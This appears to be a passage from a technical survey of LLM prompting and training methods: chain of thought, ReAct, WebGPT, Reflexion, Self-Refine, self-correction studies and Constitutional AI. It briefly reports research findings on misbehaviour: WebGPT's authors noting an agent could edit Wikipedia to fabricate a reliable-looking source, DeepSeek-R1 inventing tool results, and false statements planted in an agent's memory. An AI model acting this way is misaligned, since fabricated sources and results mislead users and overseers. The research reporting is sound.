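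Wei and colleagues tested several explanations by altering the worked examples.

- With a row of dots in place of the steps, the models did about as well as with no reasoning. Extra tokens alone did not help.
- With the reasoning placed after the answer, the models again did no better. So the benefit was not just that the examples brought relevant knowledge to the surface.
- With only an equation before the answer, accuracy rose on problems of one or two steps but hardly at all on GSM8K, where turning the story into an equation is the hard part.

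The content of the steps therefore seems to matter, as does their position before the answer. The dots are weaker evidence than they look, because there were only as many of them as characters in the equation, far fewer than in a full explanation, and nobody had trained the models to use them.

The experiments show that written steps raise accuracy on average, but not that the steps give the real cause of an answer. The model may reach a particular answer by a route that its text leaves out. Wei and colleagues call it an open question which computations support an answer. They read 50 chains that ended in a correct answer and found two that had reached it by coincidence, through faulty reasoning. It is harder still to determine whether such text is faithful enough for people to monitor an agent by reading it.

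### ReAct: reasoning between actions

A model that uses only chain-of-thought reasoning cannot look up facts, so a fact it invents in an early step can make all the later steps wrong. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) let the model alternate between reasoning and using a tool.

ReAct makes a small change to the usual definition of an agent. At step t, the agent has a context cₜ, which holds all observations and actions so far, and chooses an action with probability π(aₜ | cₜ). Ordinarily the action comes from a set A of commands. ReAct enlarges this set to A ∪ L, where L is all possible text. An action chosen from L is called a thought. It doesn't affect the outside world or return an observation, but it joins the context and so influences the next choice.

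HotpotQA is a benchmark of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. For this task, the commands were *search*, which returned the first five sentences of an article, *lookup*, which found the next sentence containing a given phrase, and *finish*, which submitted the answer. The prompt contained six complete runs written by hand. A run on the question of which magazine began first, *Arthur's Magazine* or *First for Women*, might look like this in shortened form:

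| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need the year each magazine began. | search[Arthur's Magazine] | American literary periodical, 1844–1846 |
| 2 | That one began in 1844. Now the other. | search[First for Women] | Women's magazine, started in 1989 |
| 3 | 1844 is earlier than 1989. | finish[Arthur's Magazine] | |

The model writes the thoughts and actions, and the scaffold adds the observations. Later versions often replace the handwritten runs with instructions. A typical prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the tools, describes the format and adds rules such as always thinking before acting.

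Yao and colleagues tested what the thoughts and actions each contributed by deleting one or both from the same example runs. They ran all the prompts below on PaLM 540B. In the FEVER test, the model judges whether Wikipedia supports a claim.

| Prompt | HotpotQA | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Neither reasoning nor acting | 28.7% | 57.1% |
| Reasoning only (chain of thought) | 29.4% | 56.3% |
| Acting only | 25.7% | 58.9% |
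| ReAct | 27.4% | 60.9% |
| Self-consistency with 21 chains | 33.4% | 60.4% |
| ReAct first, then self-consistency if it found no answer | 35.1% | 62.0% |
| Self-consistency first, then ReAct if no answer won half the votes | 34.2% | 64.6% |

Adding thoughts to actions improved scores in both tests, but only by about two points. On HotpotQA, ReAct did slightly worse than a prompt with no search tool. The researchers read 200 runs to see why. Invented facts or steps accounted for 56% of the failures with chain of thought and none of those with ReAct. But reasoning errors, including loops in which the model repeated the same thought and action, accounted for 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% for chain of thought. Another 23% of ReAct's failures came from searches that returned nothing useful. Combining the two methods worked best because they failed in different ways.

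Thoughts made a much larger difference in ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household tasks such as finding a pepper shaker and putting it in a drawer. A task can take more than 50 steps. The best of six ReAct prompts completed 71% of 134 games, and the best acting-only prompt completed 45%. Without thoughts, the model often lost track of what it had already done or failed to break the goal into parts. ReAct also beat BUTLER, an agent that was trained to imitate 100,000 expert runs for each type of task and completed 37%. That comparison is somewhat too favorable to prompting, because Yao and colleagues left out a fine-tuned GPT-2 that did much better than BUTLER. They excluded it because it had been trained on all task types together.

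*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the explanation for the ALFWorld result. In its experiments, success depended on how closely the examples in the prompt resembled the task, not on interleaving thoughts with actions or on the content of the thoughts. Changes as small as a synonym could lower performance. The original result may have the same cause, since each ALFWorld prompt used two solved games of exactly the type being tested.

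The same study contains an early example of fine-tuning models to use a prompting method. With PaLM models of 8 and 62 billion parameters, ReAct was the worst of the four basic prompts, because these models could not learn both reasoning and acting from a few examples. Yao and colleagues then fine-tuned them on 3,000 successful runs from a prompted model. ReAct became the best method, and the fine-tuned 62-billion-parameter model beat every prompt they had tried on the 540-billion-parameter model. Fine-tuning on plain answers or chains of thought did much worse, probably because it taught the models to memorize facts instead of looking them up.

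### WebGPT: the same kind of agent, trained

OpenAI trained a question-answering agent a year before ReAct. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gave GPT-3 a text-only browser with commands to search, follow a link, scroll, quote a passage and stop. After browsing, the model wrote a paragraph-length answer with its quotations as references. It wrote no thoughts between commands. Each step began with a fresh context, and the model's only memory was a summary of the current state that the scaffold supplied.

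Nakano and colleagues used the components of the InstructGPT training method and measured most of them separately. The questions came mainly from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The results are for the 175-billion-parameter model.

| Part | What it required | What it contributed |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | About 6,000 browsing sessions by people | The ability to use the browser at all |
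| Reward model | About 16,000 comparisons between answers | A score for each answer, with no effect on behavior by itself |
| Best-of-64 selection | 64 attempts at each question, of which the reward model picked one | Labelers preferred the result to the SFT model's answer 68% of the time |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | Further training against the reward model | Labelers preferred the result to the SFT model's answer 58% of the time |

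SFT was necessary here because plain GPT-3 could not produce commands in the right format. Better tuning of SFT alone closed much of the gap that the researchers had first seen between SFT and reinforcement learning. After further training with human preferences, labelers preferred the agent's best-of-64 answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, which imitation alone would not be expected to achieve.

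Reinforcement learning added little to best-of-64 selection, and Nakano and colleagues left it out of the final WebGPT models. They suggest several reasons for the small gain. Selection uses far more computation per question, and with 64 attempts the agent can visit many more websites and judge afterwards which were useful. Reinforcement learning also makes a policy's outputs less varied, so selection has fewer distinct answers to choose from. Both methods also optimize the same imperfect reward model. Reinforcement learning takes less computation in use, however, because it needs only one attempt per question.

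ReAct needed six handwritten runs, while WebGPT needed thousands of demonstrations and comparisons. However, the two systems were never evaluated on the same test. HotpotQA has short answers that a program can check, while WebGPT wrote explanations that only people could judge. Training also carried a risk that prompting a fixed model does not. Nakano and colleagues noted that if the browser had been able to fill in forms, the model could have edited Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source. Reinforcement learning would probably have strengthened that behavior if the model had ever happened to try it.

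### What the prompt still adds in 2025 and 2026

Chain-of-thought prompts were a remedy for models that answered too soon. They have less left to do in newer models that reason unasked.

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, asked eight models 198 graduate-level science questions, 25 times under each prompt. Among models without built-in reasoning, "Think step by step" raised average accuracy by as much as 13.5% compared with telling the model to answer directly. But some became less consistent, and the number of questions Gemini Pro 1.5 answered correctly in all 25 trials fell. Among reasoning models, the phrase raised accuracy by 2.9% for o3-mini and 3.1% for o4-mini but lowered it by 3.3% for Gemini Flash 2.5, and answers took 20% to 80% longer.

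Worked examples can now lower a model's accuracy. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested three small models from 2024 on GSM8K. Mathstral, a 7-billion-parameter model trained for mathematics, scored 83.8% with the problem alone and 86.1% with the step-by-step phrase, but at most 74.2% with worked examples from the benchmark. Copying the examples' style and format seems to have interfered with its problem solving. Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model, still gained 14 points from the phrase.

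The benefit of chain-of-thought prompting also depends on the task. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) combined results from more than 100 papers with new tests of 14 models and found large gains mainly in mathematics and logic. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, reasoning made almost no difference unless the question or the response contained an equals sign.

The remaining gain from step-by-step prompting has become hard to measure, because a model asked for only the answer may reason anyway. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, got direct answers in two ways. They either asked the model for the final answer without any working, or wrote the opening of the answer for it and cut the answer off after 16 tokens. On competition mathematics, a step-by-step prompt improved the score of Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship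 model with its reasoning mode off, by 2.7 points compared with the first method and 16.0 compared with the second. With the first method, the model had written long answers to 79% of the questions despite being asked not to show any working.

The 2.7-point gain is what a user gets from adding the phrase to a normal request. The 16.0-point gain is closer to the effect of written reasoning itself, although cutting a model off can disturb its answers in other ways. When 29 smaller open models were compared in pairs, switching from one measure to the other changed which model gained more in about one pair in five. The flagship models of three leading developers no longer let users turn reasoning off, so Ariel and colleagues recommend that every such study state how it obtained its direct answers.

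Built-in reasoning uses many tokens. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), turning on a small Qwen model's thinking mode raised its accuracy from 53.0% to 77.1%, but also raised the average answer length from 1,943 to 8,728 tokens. The 1,943-token average suggests that the model often kept reasoning with the mode off. In *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025), prompts that asked for concise reasoning shortened chains of thought by up to 60% with little loss of accuracy.

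The ReAct loop has lasted longer than the prompts that first produced it. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) describes agents in which a reasoning model generates its own reasoning at every step, calls one or more tools and receives the results in its context. Models now learn in training to produce the thoughts that Yao's team had to demonstrate by hand.

In *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios* (2025), Zhou, Tie and colleagues ran ReAct agents with ordinary and reasoning models. The table shows four of the eight models, with time and token use relative to GPT-4o.

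| Model | Writing a plan | Calling tools | ALFWorld | HotpotQA | Time | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | 89% | 89% | 29% | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60% | 83% | 95% | 31% | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning) | 91% | 86% | 89% | 31% | 5.5 | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 94% | 16% | 84% | 44% | 13 | 1.4 |

Reasoning models were far better at planning, but not at ALFWorld, the task on which written thoughts had helped PaLM most. The gap between 95% and 89% is only three of 55 games, so it is better read as no clear difference than as a loss. DeepSeek-R1 scored low on calling tools because it tended to make up results when real ones were unavailable, a fault that ReAct's access to outside information was meant to fix. The models also differ in many ways besides reasoning, so the table cannot show how much the ReAct format still adds to a model that already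 reasons before it acts.

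## Reflexion and self-critique by prompting, 2023

A ReAct agent that fails a task begins its next attempt with the same prompt, so it often makes the same mistake again. In 2023, researchers tried to change this by having the model criticize its own work in writing, without further training. Reflexion saves the criticism for a new attempt at the whole task, while Self-Refine uses it to edit a single piece of text. Both methods greatly improved results on some tasks. Later that year, other researchers found that such gains could disappear when the model had no external feedback on whether its answers were wrong.

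### How Reflexion works

Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, build the agent from three parts. The actor is a language model that attempts the task. The evaluator scores the attempt, often only as a success or a failure. The self-reflection model is a language model that reads the failed attempt and its score and writes a short lesson. The parts work in a loop:

1. The actor attempts the task, and the scaffold records its thoughts, actions and observations.
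2. The evaluator scores the record. If it counts as a success, the loop ends.
3. The self-reflection model writes a lesson, and the scaffold adds it to a memory.
4. The scaffold resets the task, and the actor tries again with the memory in its context.

The memory holds only the latest one to three lessons because context windows were short. With the memory m, ReAct's action probability π(aₜ | cₜ) becomes π(aₜ | cₜ, m), and a failure changes only m.

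Reflexion combined methods from the start, since its actor usually used a chain-of-thought or ReAct prompt. The evaluator varied by task, which matters for the later dispute.

| Task | Actor | How the evaluator judged an attempt | Lessons kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household text games) | ReAct | A hand-written rule that detected repeated actions or more than 30 actions; in another version, a language model | 3 |
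| HotPotQA (questions about Wikipedia) | Chain of thought or ReAct | Comparison with the correct answer | 3 |
| Programming | A prompt that asks for code | Up to six tests that the model wrote itself | 1 |

In one ALFWorld game, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. After searching the drawers, it found a mug and a lamp on desk 1 and picked up the mug. It then went to desk 2 and tried twice to use a lamp that was not there. After failing, it wrote that it should have looked for the lamp first, and that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second attempt, it went straight to desk 1, took the mug and switched on the lamp.

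The first half of that lesson was doubtful, since the agent again took the mug before using the lamp and still succeeded. The useful half was the lamp's location, which the agent had seen but not used during the first attempt.

### Where it helped and where it did not

On ALFWorld, a GPT-3 agent with Reflexion completed 130 of 134 games within 12 attempts. A ReAct agent that simply started again after each failure stopped improving after six or seven attempts and finished 22 percentage points lower. A game counts as completed here if any attempt succeeded, so these figures are not comparable with ReAct's 71% on a single attempt.

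On 100 HotPotQA questions, Reflexion raised the accuracy of GPT-4 with ReAct from 39% to 51%. Shinn and colleagues also tested whether the written lesson was necessary. For this test, they gave an agent the relevant Wikipedia text, so it could reason without searching. Rereading its last failed attempt improved the agent's accuracy somewhat, and writing a lesson about that attempt added 8 percentage points more.

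The best-known results are in programming. The scaffold ran each program against tests the model had written. If any test failed, it prompted the model to write a lesson from the failure and a new version of the program.

| Benchmark | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 with Reflexion |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 80.1% | 91.0% |
| HumanEval, Rust (50 hardest problems) | 60.0% | 68.0% |
| MBPP, Python | 80.1% | 77.1% |
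| MBPP, Rust | 70.9% | 75.4% |
| LeetCode, 40 hard problems, Python | 7.5% | 15.0% |

Shinn and colleagues attribute the loss on MBPP in Python to the tests the agent wrote for itself. HumanEval and MBPP are both collections of short programming problems, but programs that passed all of the agent's tests were still wrong 16.3% of the time on MBPP, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. The agent submitted such programs without trying again.

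That explains why Reflexion had little to gain on MBPP, but not why it did worse than GPT-4 alone, which would have submitted the same wrong programs. Apart from chance, Reflexion could only do worse by breaking correct programs. The paper's figures suggest this happened because the agent often tried to repair code that already worked. On MBPP, 59% of the programs that failed their tests were actually correct, compared with 40% on HumanEval.

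Reflexion made no clear difference on WebShop, a simulated online store where the agent must find and buy a product that matches a request. Shinn and colleagues stopped after four attempts at 100 tasks because the agent was not improving and its lessons were unhelpful. They suggest the task needs more varied exploration than the lessons encouraged. Reflexion also did not help StarChat-beta, a much weaker model than GPT-4, which scored 26% on HumanEval with and without it.

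### Separating the tests from the lessons

Unlike plain GPT-4, a Reflexion agent runs tests, writes lessons and makes several attempts. Shinn and colleagues ran the agent on the 50 hard Rust problems without the tests and, separately, without the lessons.

| Version | Runs its own tests | Writes lessons | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | No | No | 60% |
| Lessons only | No | Yes | 52% |
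| Tests only | Yes | No | 60% |
| Reflexion | Yes | Yes | 68% |

Without tests, the agent had no signal to stop, so it kept editing programs that were already correct. When it had tests but no lessons, the tests exposed errors that its repairs did not address. On these problems, tests and lessons helped only when used together. The evidence is weak, however, because a difference of 8 points on this benchmark is only four problems.

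Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) reran Reflexion for *AI Agents That Matter* and got less favorable results. They compared it with methods that involve no self-criticism. In one, GPT-4 wrote up to five programs, stopping when one passed the example tests that came with the problem. Another did the same but gradually raised the temperature, which makes the model's output more random. The table gives averages over five runs on HumanEval, with the API cost of one run.

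| Method | GPT-4, April 2024 version | Cost | GPT-4, June 2023 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 89.6% | $1.93 | 86.5% |
| Reflexion | 87.8% | $3.90 | 80.2% |
| Retry | 92.0% | $2.51 | 88.8% |
| Retry with rising temperature | 93.2% | $2.45 | 90.6% |

Reflexion cost more than the retries and did worse than GPT-4 alone. The comparison is not quite even, because the retries used tests supplied with the problems, while Reflexion's published settings have the model write its own. It therefore shows that starting over with a few reliable tests can work better than using a written lesson with unreliable ones, but not how much lessons would help if the tests were reliable. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that reflection may be more useful on harder programming tasks such as those in SWE-bench.

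### Self-Refine

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon et al., 2023) uses the same model to write a draft, give feedback on it, and revise it based on that feedback, with a separate prompt for each step. The feedback and revision steps repeat up to four times, with all earlier drafts and feedback in the context. In one example, the draft is a program that adds the numbers from 1 to N in a loop. The feedback is that the loop is slow and could be replaced with the formula N(N + 1)/2, which the next version uses. Unlike Reflexion, the method does not run the program or take any other action between drafts.

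| Task | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 with Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue replies (share of comparisons won) | 25.4% | 74.6% |
| Using 20 to 30 given concepts in a text | 15.0% | 45.0% |
| Making code faster | 27.3% | 36.0% |
| Math word problems | 92.9% | 93.1% |

The feedback itself mattered more on some tasks than on others. When ChatGPT had to reverse the sentiment of a review, it scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with general feedback and 0 with none. When the task was to make code faster, the corresponding scores were 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8, so rewriting without feedback did nearly as well.

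Math scores hardly improved because the model seldom detected its mistakes. ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good on 94% of the math problems. When an outside source indicated which answers were wrong, scores improved by more than 5 points.

### Self-correction without outside feedback

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) turned this weakness into a general objection in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They define intrinsic self-correction as revision by the model alone, without a tool, person or correct answer to check its answer against. In their tests, the model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems and answered again.

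In one version, the scaffold compared every answer with the correct one and stopped the loop as soon as they matched. GPT-4's accuracy on the GSM8K word problems rose from 95.5% to 97.5%. In the other version, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. On the everyday-knowledge questions of CommonsenseQA, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

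Self-criticism can seem to help even when it is useless if the correct answers are used to tell the model which of its answers are wrong. With this help, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. But each question has five options, so ruling out a wrong answer leaves four. Two random guesses among those four would correct half of the mistakes and raise accuracy to about 88%.

Huang and colleagues also compared self-criticism with other ways of using the same amount of computation. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model read and criticize one another's answers. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated for two rounds produced nine answers per question and scored 83.0% on GSM8K. Self-consistency, which takes a majority vote over independent answers, scored 88.2% with nine answers. A single answer scored 76.7%, so debate helped, but less than simple voting over the same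 number of answers.

Huang and colleagues' last objection concerns Self-Refine's task of writing a text from a list of concepts. The original prompt did not clearly say that the text had to include every concept, so the feedback step partly served to explain the task. With Self-Refine's prompts, self-correction raised the share of concepts GPT-3.5 covered from 44.0% to 67.0%. When Huang and colleagues added the requirement to the first prompt, the model's first response covered 81.8%, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1%.

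"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" limits its claim to reasoning and acknowledges that models can often recognize an inappropriate response. Anthropic had relied on this ability in 2022, when it used a model's self-critiques to produce training data for Constitutional AI.

### When revision pays

A short formula connects most of these results. Let a be the accuracy of the first answers. The fix rate f is the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and the break rate b is the share of correct answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is

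Δ = (1 − a) · f − a · b

Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly and revision fixes a quarter of its mistakes. The fixes add 0.2 × 0.25 = 5 percentage points. If revision also makes 5% of the correct answers wrong, it loses 0.8 × 0.05 = 4 points, for a net gain of 1. If it makes 10% of them wrong, it loses 8 points, for a net loss of 3.

Setting Δ to zero gives the highest break rate at which revision does no harm, b = f(1 − a)/a. For a given f, this limit falls as the model's initial accuracy a rises.

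| Accuracy of first answers | Gain from fixing 25% of mistakes | Highest break rate without a net loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5 points | 25% |
| 80% | 5 points | 6.3% |
| 95% | 1.3 points | 1.3% |

If the scaffold has the correct answers, it triggers a revision only when the model's answer is wrong, so the break rate is zero and accuracy cannot fall. GPT-4 first answered 191 of 200 GSM8K questions correctly. With correct answers available, two rounds of revision fixed four of its nine mistakes. Without them, its score fell by 13 questions, so it must have spoiled at least 13 of the 191 correct answers (6.8%), which is more than the nine mistakes it could have fixed.

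The formula also shows that a model may recognize its mistakes fairly well and still lose accuracy by revising its answers. In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) challenged ten models' answers on seven classification tasks with questions such as "Are you sure?" On average, the models changed 46% of their answers and lost about 17 points of accuracy. GPT-4, among the models least likely to change their answers, changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its correct ones. Since 88.4% of its first answers were correct, it could gain at most 3.5 points from those changes and would lose about 9.2. Its measured accuracy fell by 6.4 points.

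### How far the objection reaches Reflexion

Huang and colleagues list Reflexion among the methods that depended on correct answers, which is right for its question-answering results. They had GPT-4 answer from memory, using the same 100 HotPotQA questions and prompt as Reflexion. When they used the correct answers to decide when to stop the loop, accuracy rose from 49% to 59%. Without them, it stayed at 49% after one round and dropped to 43% after the second. A hundred questions are too few for a precise estimate, but these results show no sign that the written criticism helped by itself.

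The ALFWorld result is more convincing. The game signals when a task is complete, and many real tasks have a comparable signal, such as a booking confirmation. The ReAct agent in the comparison also had this signal, so the signal cannot explain why the agent with lessons did better.

In programming, some of the feedback came from running the code, which gave the model new information, such as a compiler error or a function's return value. But the model also wrote the tests, so the expected values could be wrong. The fix rate therefore depends on how many wrong programs fail their tests, and the break rate on how many correct programs fail them. The tests were good enough for a large gain on HumanEval but not on MBPP.

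The Rust experiment also supports the objection. When Reflexion's agent had to criticize its programs without running any tests, its score dropped from 60% to 52%. Huang and colleagues found the same pattern on word problems. They recommend using outside feedback, such as the results of running code, when it is available, so their findings do not conflict with Reflexion's better programming results.

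### The wording of the request

Some answers in these experiments got worse because the prompt implied a mistake. Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, give the example of a question about where to find a snake in tall grass. GPT-3.5 correctly answered "field". When asked to review the answer and find problems with it, the model reasoned that snakes also live in forests and switched to "tropical forest". It kept "field" when asked to verify whether the answer was the most appropriate one.

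Liu and colleagues repeated the tests with neutral prompts and the temperature set to zero. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 94.5% to 95%, whereas the prompt that asked it to find problems in its answer lowered accuracy to 89.5%. Self-correction with neutral prompts improved each of four models by 0.6 to 1.1 points on average across six benchmarks.

This shows that self-correction need not do harm, but the benefit is small for three model calls instead of one. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, a majority vote over three answers raised GSM8K accuracy by almost 6 points. The neutral prompts seem to have helped mainly by lowering the break rate, since the model changed fewer of its correct answers.

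A user's tone has a similar effect. In the tests by Laban and colleagues, asking "Are you absolutely certain about that?" lowered accuracy by an average of 7.2 points. "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered it by 22.9, although it contains no more evidence about the answer than the first question.

### Tests of newer models, 2025 and 2026

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) measured how often 29 open-weight models corrected wrong answers and how often they changed right answers to wrong ones when revising. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage. It did so in 10 of 28 on GSM8K and in 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, a test of causal reasoning. The effect varied greatly between models.

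| Model and benchmark | First accuracy | Fix rate | Break rate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | +6.5 points |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | +1.7 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 points |

The two Llama models fixed the same share of their mistakes, and the larger one changed a far smaller share of its correct answers to wrong ones. It still lost accuracy because it started with many more correct answers. The smaller model's first score is unusually low for GSM8K, so part of its gain may come from a first prompt that did not bring out its ability.

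Zhang tested five revision prompts on 11 models using BoolQ. All five lowered average accuracy, though the neutral prompt lowered it least.

A scaffold could avoid some harmful revisions by asking for one only when the first answer looks doubtful. Zhang trained classifiers to make this choice from signals such as the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while selective revision raised it to 86.0%. On Corr2Cause, revision raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but selective revision left it at 56.1% because the classifier blocked the revisions. Zhang calls these results exploratory because incomplete records make it uncertain whether every classifier was tested on fresh examples.

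Self-correction works best where a model can easily check an answer. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested several commercial and open models on SAT puzzles, which ask for true or false values that satisfy a logical formula. Finding the values can be very hard, but checking them only means substituting them into the formula. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 75.6% to 93.6%, DeepSeek V3.1 from 78.6% to 92.7%, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview from 97% to 100%.

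Claude Haiku 4.5's results varied widely by task. On the SAT puzzles, it fixed about 74% of its mistakes and made none of its correct answers wrong. On the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a set of hard reasoning problems, it fixed about 20% of its mistakes but made about 38% of its correct answers wrong, so its accuracy fell from 35.0% to 34.5%. In the word game Codenames, it replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns and scored lower as a result.

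Stav and colleagues also found gains on most other benchmarks, though usually much smaller ones. They compared self-correction only with a single answer, so they did not test whether a vote over several answers would have done as well, as it did for GPT-3.5 in 2023.

Many requests have no simple check like substitution. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) has 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including law and the humanities, and a checklist of about ten requirements for each problem. A response passed only if another model, GPT-4.1, judged that it met every requirement. The table compares first responses with those on the fifth turn.

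| Model | First response | After revising alone | After learning which requirements it had missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 91.4% |

The models could make a change once they knew what to change. When Lee and colleagues revealed only half of the requirements, the models met most of those and still struggled with the rest. The researchers conclude that the difficulty lies in finding what needs fixing. That is probably only part of the explanation. A model may omit a point because it did not know the point was required, and the checklist also reveals the examiner's criteria, as the feedback prompt in Self-Refine's concept task did.

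DeepSeek-R1 already checks and corrects itself while writing its first response, which may be one reason why asking a reasoning model to look again adds so little. On later turns, its reasoning became 70% shorter, and it mostly confirmed what it had written. Developers can also train a model specifically to revise its answers, which may change how often it corrects wrong answers and how often it spoils right ones in a way that a prompt does not.

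Whether a model points out an error also depends on where the error appears. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a false statement, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's own earlier reasoning and asked the model to check its work. They then presented the same statement as if it had come from a user, a tool or a stored memory. On math problems, Llama-3.3-70B never explicitly rejected the error in its own reasoning, but rejected it 86.7% of the time when it was presented as a stored memory. Claude Sonnet 4's rejection rate rose from 53.3% to 93.3% with the same change.

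Repeating a statement also draws attention to it, which probably explains some of the difference. But the label has its own effect, because Llama rejected the error only 3.3% of the time when it appeared as a tool's output. Each figure comes from 30 problems and counts only explicit corrections. Models often reached the right final answer without mentioning the error, so the method makes mistakes more visible but doesn't necessarily raise accuracy.

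These results are relevant to Reflexion because its memory feeds a model's own conclusions back to it as stored text. By default, the models Chen and colleagues tested adopted a false statement from an outside source at most 3.3% of the time, but a single instruction to trust the statement without checking it removed this resistance. A scaffold that tells its agent to follow the lessons in its memory may also remove the agent's resistance to false ones.

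## How the recipe spread and was simplified, 2022 to 2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, eight months after the InstructGPT paper, and trained it in much the same way. The release started a race among AI developers that produced many open models, as *Quo Vadis ChatGPT?* (2024) recounts. Meta and others adopted InstructGPT's sequence of SFT, reward modeling and reinforcement learning. By the end of 2024, leading open recipes still began with SFT, but simpler methods had replaced much of the later steps, and models wrote much of the training data.

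### Why developers kept the order

Some of the reasons were technical. SFT makes good responses frequent enough for reinforcement learning to strengthen. Sebastian Raschka adds that comparisons are most informative when both responses are plausible. After SFT, a model can produce such pairs and already follows the format of a conversation, so the comparisons can address finer differences. Even so, preference tuning does not mathematically require SFT first.

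Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) give a separate reason in *Llama 2* for using RLHF after SFT. The skill of the best writers limits a model that only imitates demonstrations, but people can often judge an answer they could not have written. Many of these Meta researchers had at first preferred SFT, but they found reinforcement learning highly effective for the time and money it took.

Other reasons were practical. Demonstrations became easier to produce once stronger models could write them, and developers could share datasets and software. In *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed applied studies from 2023 to 2025 and found that a growing share combined the two methods. They link this growth to better training libraries and preference datasets.

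Separate stages also suit large organizations. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, say that SFT followed by reinforcement learning in a single domain is well understood and easy for teams to run in parallel. They are writing about 2026 recipes, but earlier ones had a similar advantage because each stage passed a finished set of weights to the next and developers could measure what each stage added.

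These practical advantages would have favored the SFT-then-RLHF order even if it did not produce the best model. Anthropic did not follow it in its 2022 experiments on Constitutional AI, where it trained its ordinary RLHF models directly from pretrained ones. It had previously added a step that trained a model to behave as if it had been given a certain prompt, but dropped this step because reinforcement learning improved the model far more.

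### Constitutional AI, 2022

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful responses. They replaced those labels with short written principles, which they called a constitution. The training worked as follows:

1. A model that RLHF had made helpful, but not harmless, answered a prompt designed to provoke a harmful response. In one example, a user asked for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi, and the model recommended an app.
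2. The researchers prompted the model to criticize its answer according to one of 16 principles, chosen at random. It wrote that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal.
3. They prompted it to rewrite the answer to remove the harm. They ran the critique and revision four times for each prompt.
4. They fine-tuned a pretrained model on the original prompts and the revised answers, leaving out the critiques. To keep the model useful, they added helpful answers to ordinary requests.
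5. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. Another model judged which one better followed a principle, chosen at random from a second set of 16.
6. A reward model learned from these AI judgements about harm and from human judgements about helpfulness. Reinforcement learning then trained the fine-tuned model against it.

People wrote 42,496 of the harmful prompts, and a model wrote another 140,335. The method still used 135,296 human judgements of helpfulness, so it removed human labels only for harm.

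In one version of step 5, the phrase "Let's think step-by-step" prompted the judge to reason before answering. Chain of thought made large models better judges on a test of 438 comparisons. But the reasoning usually named a winner outright, so the judge gave one answer a probability close to 100%. Training on these labels led to extreme responses. Bai and colleagues got better results by limiting every probability to between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model matches a 60% label by scoring the preferred answer only about 0.4 higher than the other, while a label near 100% keeps pushing the two scores further apart.

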